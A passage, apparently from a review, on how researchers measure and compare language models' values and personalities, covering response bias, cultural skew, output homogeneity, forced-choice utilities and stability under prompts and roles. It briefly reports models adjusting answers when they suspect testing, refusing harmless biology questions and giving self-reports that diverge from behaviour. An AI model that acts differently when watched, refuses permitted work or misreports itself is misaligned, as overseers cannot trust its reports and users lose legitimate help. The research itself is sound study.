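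The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A personality score adds up answers to many items, so idiosyncrasies largely cancel out, while bias doesn't. Suppose that a model's reaction to each item differs from the other models' by 0.7 points in a random direction, and that its response bias is half a point. Over 60 items, roughly the number per trait in the personality questionnaire, the idiosyncrasies average out to about 0.7/√60 ≈ 0.09 points, but the bias is still 0.5. The personality score then reflects mostly bias, even though the model differs from the others more in its reactions to individual items. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, those reactions are part of the noise.

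The percentages also have different bases, since the 81–90% is a share of the variation between models and the 16.9% is a share of all variation in the ratings, including the large differences between words.

Two people with the same agreeableness score may react quite differently to gambling, hunting or a joke about religion. The values that matter for AI risk might also consist mostly of a model's reactions to particular cases, and a survey that averages those reactions would miss such differences.

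It is unclear whether 16.9% is a lot, because Kriegmair and Wulff did not have a group of people rate the same words several times each. Marti and colleagues estimated that people hold at least ten versions of each common concept, which suggests that individuals differ a lot, but that study used different questions. The models' average ratings correlated with published human ratings between 0.48 and 0.67, so the models were not just reproducing the average person's ratings with added noise.

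Morality ratings showed unusually high response bias. A model that gives most words low morality ratings might tend to choose low numbers whatever the question, or it might apply strict moral standards. The morality scale has no reverse version, so the method can't separate these two explanations. Some of what Kriegmair and Wulff count as bias may therefore be a difference in values.

### Narrow, flattering profiles

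In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine commercial models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The models scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, and their scores fell within a narrower range. Their extraversion scores had much the same distribution as people's. On the other questionnaires, most models rejected cruelty, dominance over other groups and excuses for immoral conduct.

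This doesn't look like a simple preference for high or low numbers, because the models agreed with descriptions of kindness and disagreed with descriptions of cruelty. Yet the models Meyer and colleagues tested scored close to the midpoint on all five traits after adjustment for bias. The difference probably comes partly from the models, since most of those Meyer and colleagues tested were open-weight and some were very small. It may also come from the instructions, because Shao and colleagues told the models to answer as AI systems.

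A simple explanation for this kind of profile is that developers train assistants to be helpful, calm and decent, and the answers that describe such a character are also the flattering ones. Reverse items don't protect against this, because a model that gives the most respectable answer to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" will answer them in opposite directions, just as a calm person would, and the equation will count the result as a trait. People also favor flattering answers, but no one has trained them on millions of examples of good answers. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which may push them further towards the answers an assistant ought to give.

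A narrow range is also more likely with nine models than with a large human sample. Shao and colleagues ran the same nine models repeatedly, so their range shows how little those models differ from each other and from run to run, not how much AI systems could differ.

The unanswered questions were among the most informative results. Shao and colleagues gave each model up to five attempts to choose a permitted answer, but 13.3% of items remained unanswered, from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The proportion was 27% for statements about emotional stability and 27% for those about loyalty, but below 3.4% for those about cruelty or dominance. The models readily rated whether something was wrong, but often gave no usable answer when a statement assumed that they had moods or belonged to a group. Their scores for emotional stability therefore reflect only the items they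 answered.

Shao and colleagues could identify which of the nine models had produced a set of answers about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Using only the pattern of unanswered items, they were right 67–78% of the time. The models' profiles therefore recur, but a stable response bias would also make a model recognisable, so this doesn't show that the questionnaires measured the traits they are named after.

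The clearest sign that profiles depend on the test comes from a study in Russian. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models eleven questionnaires on personality, anxiety, depression and aggression. Almost all the models scored high on neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, so they looked anxious, whereas Shao and colleagues' models looked calm.

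The two studies differ in ways that might matter. Fedorinina and colleagues sent each questionnaire in a single message and chose the wording of their instructions partly because it produced the fewest refusals. Shao and colleagues sent one item at a time and allowed models not to answer. A model that must say how often it feels tense may score differently from one that can decline. The personality scores in the Russian study hardly changed from run to run, so repeating the test would not have revealed the disagreement.

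In Shao and colleagues' data, a model's developer explained little of the variation between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles, but the two Gemini models were far apart. In Chinese, the models tended to put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and less on fairness, than in English. These shifts were small but matched the direction of a real cultural difference, which raises the question of whose answers the models have learned.

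### Which people the models resemble

Human averages combine very different societies, and a model could be close to one of them and far from the rest. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility for an early GPT model, using World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. They asked the model each question 1,000 times, to match the size of a national sample, and compared its answers with those of the human respondents on 262 variables.

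The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by countries such as Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were the furthest away. The match tended to be worse for nations culturally further from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had data on both. It tended to be better for richer countries and for countries where more people used the internet. This is probably because most of the training text came from people in wealthy Western societies.

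A similar pattern appeared in a test of how people group things. Asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, some people choose hair and beard, because both are the same kind of thing, while others choose hair and shampoo, because people wash hair with shampoo. Westerners tend to choose by category. The model did too, to about the same extent as people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

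Atari and colleagues found that the model's answers were closest to those from Western countries, but that it was still an outlier among all the nations. When they reduced the answers to the main dimensions on which the nations differ, the model fell outside the national range on two of them. Its relative similarity to Western countries therefore does not show that it answers like a typical Westerner.

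That GPT model is out of date, but a test of newer models had a similar result. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reports that *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models, using questions that separate people well on two axes. One axis runs from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on personal freedom, or self-expression. Tunguz, an investor who summarised the results, notes that most models were at the secular, self-expressive end, far from most countries. He was surprised at how much the models differed from each other. The two furthest towards self-expression, from Google in the United States and Alibaba in China, were close together.

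Zhang and colleagues' results and Tunguz's both fit a group of models that differ from the average human in the same direction and also differ noticeably from each other. Zhang and colleagues found a tight cluster, but the commercial models in their table still range from 0.54 to 1.51 in distance from the human average, and half of them come from one company. Tunguz's models are more scattered, and the amount of scatter depends partly on which models and questions the researchers chose.

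Language models' answers differ from those of humanity as a whole partly because they lean Western, which makes the difference less alien than its size alone would imply. If an AI system is secular and individualistic, many millions of people share that outlook, and a Pakistani farmer might find a Dutch atheist's answers about as strange as a chatbot's. This part of the difference raises a familiar worry about whose culture spreads. The part that puts models outside the range of all nations has no human counterpart, and the surveys give little idea of what it consists of.

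### Whether human tests are valid for models

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it claims to measure. One reason to think questionnaires are valid for people is that the answers predict behaviour. Evidence of this kind is much weaker for language models, and without it a value score describes only how a model answers questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' descriptions of themselves corresponded only weakly to what they did.

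Many of the items also assume a human life, such as "I like to go to parties," which is meant to measure extraversion. A model's answer might reflect its best guess at what a person would say, what a helpful assistant would say, or the statistics of completed personality tests in its training text. Meyer and colleagues suggest this last effect as one reason the models were less biased on personality questionnaires than on measures of risk, which are less widely discussed. If they are right, the models did better on the personality questionnaires because they had seen more of them in training, which a psychologist testing people would treat as a serious flaw.

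A questionnaire may hide real differences in values between models if they have learned the same socially acceptable answers, or show false differences if one model tends to choose higher numbers on the rating scale. Meyer and colleagues caution against concluding that models lack stable dispositions, since a test that doesn't work for models can't show that they have none.

They recommend tests with as many reverse items as forward ones, or a statistical model that estimates bias separately. An easier but untested option is to reverse the order of the answers on half of the items. They also describe a newer method without fixed answers. Researchers give a model many rewordings of a political claim, let it reply in its own words, and classify the position it takes, while estimating how much the wording alone changes the result. The results are harder to compare with those of survey respondents,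 who chose from fixed answers, but the method is closer to how people use language models.

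## How similar models are in what they write and judge

People mostly use language models to write, explain and advise, and a model may behave differently in these tasks than its questionnaire answers suggest, so researchers have compared models' output directly. Most of these comparisons find that models resemble each other more than people resemble each other. The size of this gap depends heavily on the method, and models diverge clearly when a request forces them to put one value above another.

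### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 100 open-ended requests, which have many good answers, from real chatbot conversations. They then had 25 models answer each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness.

To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, a neural network that turns a whole text into a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists. If each list is an arrow in space, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

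similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), whose arrows each have length 5, it is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96.

The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues report these scores as 71% to 82%, but the percentages don't measure how many words or ideas the answers share. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

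The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues also asked models for a metaphor about time, and reported that 1,250 answers formed two visible clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

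### What survives the criticism

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues at Stanford re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They object mainly to the comparison with random pairs. A random pair might be an advertisement for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, whoever wrote them, because they share a topic and usually a format.

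Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified the ideas by grouping the answers' embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the texts. The median similarity was 0.72 with the groups and 0.70 with the labels, so two models could score at the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found without sharing any ideas. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8.

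The description of the time metaphors as two clusters was also inaccurate, since one metaphor dominated and many others were rare. Among answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. These shares overlap because many answers offered several metaphors. Among the answers from the original study that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Time was also among the least varied of twelve topics they tried. These corrections don't make the models look inventive, because the river metaphor was even more common than the original description implied.

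The original study did not ask people to answer the same requests, and they might compare time to a river just as often as the models did. The comparison goes back at least to the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues began to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Part of the original result still holds. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, about 61% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. But that test compared repeated answers from a single model, so it mainly supports the claim that a model's own answers resemble one another.

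The evidence on different models is weaker. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. They would have come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models therefore overlap noticeably but are still distinguishable.

### Adding a human baseline

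*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), a study in 13 languages, supplies some of the missing human answers. It uses 390 prompts that volunteers had already answered for a public dataset, usually about three volunteers per prompt. Twenty-three open-weight models each answered every prompt 50 times, and the paper calculates similarity with the same embedding model as the original study.

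| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, run again | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The human figure supports Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection, because people who answer the same prompt also score far above 0.1. The gap between models and people is real but much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggested. The fairest comparison, between different models and different people, shows a gap of 0.093. The figure for a single model has no human counterpart, because no volunteer answered the same prompt 50 times. Davey and colleagues deliberately compare it with the figure for different people, because many users now consult the same model where they would once have asked different people.

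Basque was the only language in which people's answers resembled each other more than different models' answers did. This probably doesn't mean that models are more original in Basque, because the gap in similarity between models' and people's answers tended to be smaller in languages that the models handled badly. The smallest models also sometimes produced incoherent text outside English, which made their answers look varied.

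The volunteers wrote about 585 characters per answer and the models about 2,337, which could distort the scores. Davey and colleagues checked this for repeated answers from one model by cutting all the texts to 500 characters and counting shared strings of four characters. The model's answers were still more alike than people's in all 13 languages. They did not run this check on answers from different models, so the 0.093 gap depends on a single embedding model.

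Embeddings seem to exaggerate the similarity between models. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. People rated one pair 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, though its embedding similarity was 0.85.

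Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, from shared wording to the use of lists. They put all the measures on one scale:

*N* = (distance between random answers − distance between models) / (distance between random answers − distance within one model)

*N* is 1 if two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. It was (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91 for embeddings, 0.34 for a standard measure of shared wording, and about 0.1 for how models open and close their answers.

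The scale makes models look more similar on measures of content, because most random pairs answer different prompts and so are bound to differ in content. But the features that separate the models most clearly, such as their opening phrases, have little to do with values. Sentence-by-sentence matching of content still gave *N* = 0.81, so the models mostly said similar things in different words.

Between 2024 and 2026, models became more consistent with themselves but did not generally become more like each other. The differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them.

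### One-word answers

Another way to avoid the problems of embeddings is to ask for a single word and count exact matches. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," asking each model eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Answers about virtues were much more varied, and the most common, honesty, made up 23%.

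People also tend to name typical examples, so Parikh compared the models with published data in which people named members of categories. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 shared categories. Word frequency doesn't explain this. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers named potato as a vegetable.

The models still differed in how conventional they were. Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which is −log₂ of its probability among the other models' answers. An answer that the other models gave half the time scores 1 bit, and one they gave an eighth of the time scores 3 bits. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open-weight model. Models with light post-training or an added persona tended to score highest, and the major companies' assistants lowest.

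Some developers publish copies of a model saved at different stages of training, which allowed Parikh to trace when the answers converged. The largest step towards the common answers came early in post-training, when developers train the model on example responses. The similarity between assistants therefore probably comes partly from how developers turn base models into assistants, not only from shared training text. By itself, it is weak evidence of shared values, since two people who both think of an oak can have very different values.

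### Who owns the sword?

Judgements about ownership are closer to values. For *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 short scenarios in which several people have a claim to the same thing, such as a sword that one person forged from another's iron. They had 108 people in China and 24 model configurations divide 100 points among the claimants in each scenario. This removes one kind of response bias, because a respondent can't give everyone a high score.

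The similarity of two answers is the share of points that both respondents allocate in the same way. If one respondent gives the smith 70 points and the iron's owner 30, and the other gives them 50 each, both give at least 50 points to the smith and 30 to the owner. They therefore share 80 of the 100 points, and the similarity is 0.80.

| Pair | Average similarity | Points to move |
|---|---|---|
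| Two people | 0.700 | 30 |
| A person and a model | 0.698 | 30 |
| Two models | 0.829 | 17 |

A model agrees with a person about as well as another person does. It would be natural to conclude that the models judge like the average person, but if they did, they would agree with people better than people agree with each other, because people are typically closer to their average than to one another. The following equations make this precise for squared distances, where the variances are totals over all the scenarios:

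average squared distance between two people = 2 × human variance

average squared distance between a person and a model = human variance + model variance + (gap between the averages)²

Xiao and colleagues found that the models' variance was 32.6% of the human variance on the main dimensions along which people's answers differed. If the average distance between a person and a model equals the average distance between two people, the squared gap between the average model and the average person must be 2 − 1 − 0.326 = 0.674 of the human variance, which makes the gap about 0.82 human standard deviations. This estimate is rough because their similarity score does not use squared distances. It suggests that the average model is nearly as far from the average person as a typical person is, so the models resemble a group of fairly ordinary people who share one outlook, rather than many copies of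 the average person.

Agreement among models can hide disagreement among humans. People split into distinct camps in 14 of the scenarios, and the models did so in only 5. In the sword scenario, one camp of people gave the smith about 14 points and a larger camp gave about 70. The models sided with the larger camp. In a scenario where two people shared a tent that one of them had bought, one human camp gave the buyer about half the points and the other gave the buyer all of them. The models settled on 70, which matched neither camp.

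The models also split on a scenario where people agreed. In it, a person uncovers a piece of amber, a wave carries it off, and somebody else finds and takes it. People said the amber belonged to the second finder, but one group of models gave that person about 40 points and the other about 70.

People also responded more strongly than the models to the value of the material. As the material went from grass to gold, people reduced the maker's share by 43 points and the models by 21. Some of these gaps may arise because the human participants were Chinese, since language models' survey answers tend to be closer to those of people in Western countries.

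### Legal standards and marked passages

Another test comes from law, where many rules require people to act "reasonably" without giving a number. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models for a reasonable amount in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. They compared the answers with those of 500 people, about half of whom estimated the ideal amount instead of a reasonable one.

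The models' answers generally tracked people's but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour the government and corporations, and their answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues regard these patterns as preliminary. If they hold up, they would be an example of answers with a small spread around an average that differs from the human one.

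People in such studies follow instructions, which may make their answers more alike than usual. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided this by using 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes on 120 web pages. They had 18 models rank the sentences on each page by importance, and compared each model's top fifth with the readers' highlights.

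Two readers might mark the same sentence only because both concentrate on the start of a page, so the researchers subtracted the overlap expected by chance given sentence position and length. Excess agreement is the remainder as a share of the sentences each reader picked. On a typical page of 70 sentences, each reader picks 14, so an excess of 0.1 means 1.4 more shared sentences than expected.

| Pair | Excess agreement | Additional shared sentences out of 14 |
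|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 | 0.6 |
| Two small models (median) | 0.041 | 0.6 |
| Any two models (median) | 0.093 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4, asked twice | 0.272 | 3.8 |

The small models agreed with each other no more than readers did, so not all language models are alike in this way. Agreement was higher among larger and newer models, with a median of 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. This need not contradict Qiu and colleagues, because two models can consider the same sentences important and still summarise them in different words. Agreement between models and readers rose too, but no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did.

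Some of the gap between models and readers comes from the study's design. All the models received the same instruction, but readers may highlight for different reasons, such as to remember a passage or to quote it. The researchers also used each model's top choices but drew at random from the marks of readers who had highlighted many sentences. When they sampled from the models in the same way, the gap between the readers and the pair of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.163 to 0.082.

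### Different priorities

Models that agree on what matters in a text can still disagree about what to do when two good things conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such disagreements. They wanted to find requests that model specifications, or specs, don't settle. A spec is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave.

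The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models turned random pairs of these values into more than 300,000 requests. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and a language model graded how far each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour).

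The researchers measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve grades for each of the two values and taking the larger. If six models scored 2 and six scored 5, the standard deviation would be 1.5, their threshold for high disagreement. More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models.

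These divisions partly followed company lines. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. When a grieving user asked for a letter in the voice of their dead father, three Claude models declined to write as him. When an undecided voter demanded a recommendation, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris. Differences in other values, such as business effectiveness, didn't follow company lines, but some models expressed those values 4.5 times as often as others.

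The researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, so the number of divisive requests is a poor guide to how often the models would disagree in ordinary conversations. No people answered the requests, so nobody knows whether twelve people would have disagreed more than the twelve models. Claude 4 Opus wrote the grading scales and identified the values each answer expressed, and another model might have identified different values.

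Some differences also came from the surrounding product rather than the model. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter. Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed were several times more likely to make all five break their own spec, often because the spec's principles conflicted or were open to interpretation. Where a developer gives no clear instruction, models seem to default to priorities that differ between companies.

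A developer's later models can also differ from its earlier ones. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* (2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI that asks 20 models to pick their favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives. Nearly every model chose Gandhi in the reporter's ten runs. Two newer Grok models always chose Elon Musk, who founded the company that made them, but the older Grok-3 preferred Gandhi. Ten runs of one question are only anecdotal evidence, but the difference between the Grok models is unlikely to be chance.

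### Forced choices between outcomes

Another approach is to infer a model's values from many choices between two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 descriptions of events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each of 23 models which of two events it preferred, swapping the order of the options to cancel any preference for the label "A" or "B".

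They then estimated a utility for each event, a number that represents how much the model favours it. In their equation, the model prefers event *x* to event *y* with probability

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an event's average utility, σ is how much that utility fluctuates from one choice to the next, and Φ is the bell-curve function from the formula for overlap. If one event's average utility is one point higher than another's and σ is one point for both, the model should choose the first event about 76% of the time. If the equation predicts most of the choices, the preferences are fairly consistent.

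The equation fitted larger models better, and the estimated utilities of more capable models were more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data causes this convergence. Most of the models clustered together on the political left when compared on 150 US policy proposals. The choices also revealed preferences that might contradict a model's answers to direct questions. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

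Later work partly supports the convergence. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) uses forced choices to rank people, companies and countries, and Parikh reports that models produce nearly identical rankings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work, preferred technical occupations to real estate, and shared many of these preferences. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This is better evidence than choices between imaginary events, because the models' choices here had consequences, though only small ones.

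The result for everyday purchases was nearly the opposite. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open-weight models choose among flights, restaurants and products. Each model's favourites were stable, but the models rarely agreed with one another, even on the most popular options, and the choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did. Perhaps training text contains a dominant view of wars and diseases but not of restaurants. The difference could also come from which models were tested, since Mazeika and colleagues found the strongest agreement among the most capable ones.

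Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave such answers between 48% and 100% of the time. If two models are nearly indifferent on some questions but lean slightly the same way, a forced-choice test may record this as agreement about values.

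The assumption that a model has one ranking is also doubtful. A model has no consistent ranking if it prefers a trip with free breakfast to the same trip without it, prefers the trip without breakfast to a concert, and prefers the concert to the trip with breakfast. *Do Models Have Coherent Values?* tests for such cycles and concludes that models are not yet fully coherent.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had seven open-weight models compare jokes and choose whom a runaway car should spare, among other tasks. No single ranking, even with random noise, could explain the inconsistencies in their choices, and a mixture of several rankings predicted new choices better. Two models with similar average preferences could have different underlying rankings, and models with different averages could still share some rankings. Mazeika and colleagues found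 convergence in average preferences, which may conceal disagreements that would matter in a particular decision.

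## How much a single model changes with prompt, role and training

If a mixture of rankings predicts a model's choices better than a single ranking does, it may be more accurate to compare the model to a crowd whose members take turns answering than to one person. To decide, we need to know how much a model's answers change when someone repeats or rewords a question, gives the model a role or trains it further, and how much one person changes over the years.

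### How steady people are

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies that had measured the same people's traits more than once. Over an interval of 6.7 years, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. A newer meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), used data from 178,503 people and also found that stability rises early in life, but it found little increase after age 25.

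The comparison of twins used the same conversion from a correlation *r* to a distance:

gap between one person's two scores / gap between two strangers = √(1 − *r*)

At a correlation of 0.74, older adults are 51% as far from their former selves as from a stranger, while college students are 68% as far.

Much of this gap is probably noise. *Measurement error in Big Five factors personality assessment*, a meta-analysis of the questionnaires' reliability, reports average retest correlations between 0.69 and 0.76 for the five traits. The correlation for older adults over 6.7 years is about the same, which suggests little real change. Correlations miss changes that everyone shares, however, such as the rise in emotional stability across the life span.

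### Asking the same question again

A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so repeating a question tests only the effect of chance. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), researchers gave 25 models a questionnaire written for language models, with scales such as boldness and deference, in 30 runs. On every scale, the correlation between runs was at least 0.965. By the formula above, two runs of one model differed by at most 19% of the gap between two models.

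Single answers are less steady. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models the same three statements twice, in identical words. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and had a correlation of only 0.55. Averaging each model's answers to 35 statements that appeared in more than one questionnaire raised the correlation to 0.915, because averaging removes most of the effect of chance, as it does for people.

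These figures somewhat overstate how stable the models' personalities are, because they partly reflect each model's steady habit of choosing high or low numbers. Models differ a lot in this response bias, and a retest correlation is higher when the individuals differ more from each other.

Whoever runs a model also partly controls how much its answers vary by chance. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, explains that a setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and its answers hardly vary. The review also cites fortnightly tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo over about four months, in which its Big Five scores remained stable across two versions of the model. This is the nearest equivalent to retesting a person, though four months is much shorter than 6.7 years.

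Repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from many people. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models. Many of the experiments asked questions with no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident. They asked each question ten times, but the answers varied so little that they instead asked each model to state a distribution of answers, which they could compare with the range of human opinion.

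### Wording, order and language

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested whether models answer personality questions differently when the questions are reordered or paraphrased. They gave open-weight models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, using 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. For most of the tests they set the temperature to zero so that chance would not add to the differences.

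The order of the questions matters because a model's earlier answers stay in its input. If a model has just agreed that it is talkative, that answer is part of the input when it rates its shyness. The answers to a single item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale even in models with more than 400 billion weights, and smaller models varied more. Letting a model reason before it answered usually increased the variation, apparently because the model produced a different justification each time.

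Tosato and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike people, lack a consistent personality. But they didn't give people the same questionnaires in 250 orders, and a rough calculation suggests that the largest models' scores vary less than a person's. Each Big Five score averages about nine items. If the items vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the score has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9 = 0.1 points. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and a retest correlation of 0.73, one person's score varies by 0.7 × √0.27 ≈ 0.36 points from one occasion to the next. The model would look less steady than the person only if the order of the questions pushed many of its answers the same way. This may happen, since the researchers report that reordering can shift trait scores considerably.

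Changing the circumstances has larger and more systematic effects. Zhang and colleagues described 625 situations to their models. Social norms significantly shifted eight of the ten values, and rank in a hierarchy shifted six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most easily, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. If people's concern for others is equally steady under pressure, the models resemble them in this respect, but nobody tested people on the same situations.

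The software around a model may affect its personality scores as much as the situation described in the prompt. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that scores were stable under neutral conditions and shifted moderately when the prompt described a particular place or event. Scores were less stable in systems that wrap a model in software for carrying out tasks. In one of these systems, AutoGen, the conscientiousness score fell far more than it did in the plain models.

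The language of the questions has a similar effect. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) put 777 questions from 21 questionnaires to six models in eight languages. On 43 of the 112 scales, the scores in another language differed from the English ones by between 5% and 20.2% of the maximum. The largest gap was in Arabic, where the models rated God's love as a much more important source of self-worth than in English. Xie and colleagues expect bilingual people to give consistent answers, but didn't test any. They also used machine translation and checked only a sample, so some of the smaller gaps may come from translation changing a question's meaning.

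### Assigned roles

A user can change a model's answers much more by telling it who to be. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues proposed a way to measure and shape a model's personality, and found that prompts can reliably raise or lower the traits it displays (*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*). Their measurements could be as reliable as personality measurements of people, but only with particular forms of prompt, as Tosato and colleagues note.

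*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested how far prompts can shape a model's answers to the MMPI-2, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements that psychologists use to assess personality and mental illness. Each prompt described an ordinary character, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising, and then one psychological tendency in a strong, weak or opposite form. The 100 characters, 15 tendencies and three forms made 4,500 combinations for each model.

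Large post-trained models shifted in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time when the tendency was strong, and 95% to 97% of the time when it was reversed. Versions without post-training were only about four percentage points less accurate. This fits the idea that base models have already learned to play many characters and post-training adds little to that ability.

These results are weak evidence about whether a model's personality is unstable, because people can play roles too. Most adults asked to fill in a questionnaire as a depressed person would shift their scores in the expected direction, and nobody would conclude that they had become depressed. The descriptions also nearly gave away the answers, since the strong form for depression described someone with a low opinion of their own abilities and prospects. However, *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and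 Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that personality prompts also change how models perform on other tasks.

Models may be worse than people at staying in a role. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters and real people, hold conversations on various topics and then answer a values questionnaire. It tested whether the characters kept their rank, as Roberts and DelVecchio did for people, for example whether the most traditional character after one conversation was also the most traditional after the next. Every model's characters were less stable than people, even though the comparison favoured the models. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are old, and newer ones may do better.

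A model can also partly stop behaving like its assigned character while still describing itself that way on a questionnaire. In *Stable Personas* (2026), when models had to show a trait strongly, their self-ratings changed by only 0.20 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation, while observers' ratings of the trait fell by 3.50 points. Asking a model which values will guide it late in a long task could therefore easily mislead a researcher.

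### Models that stand in for populations

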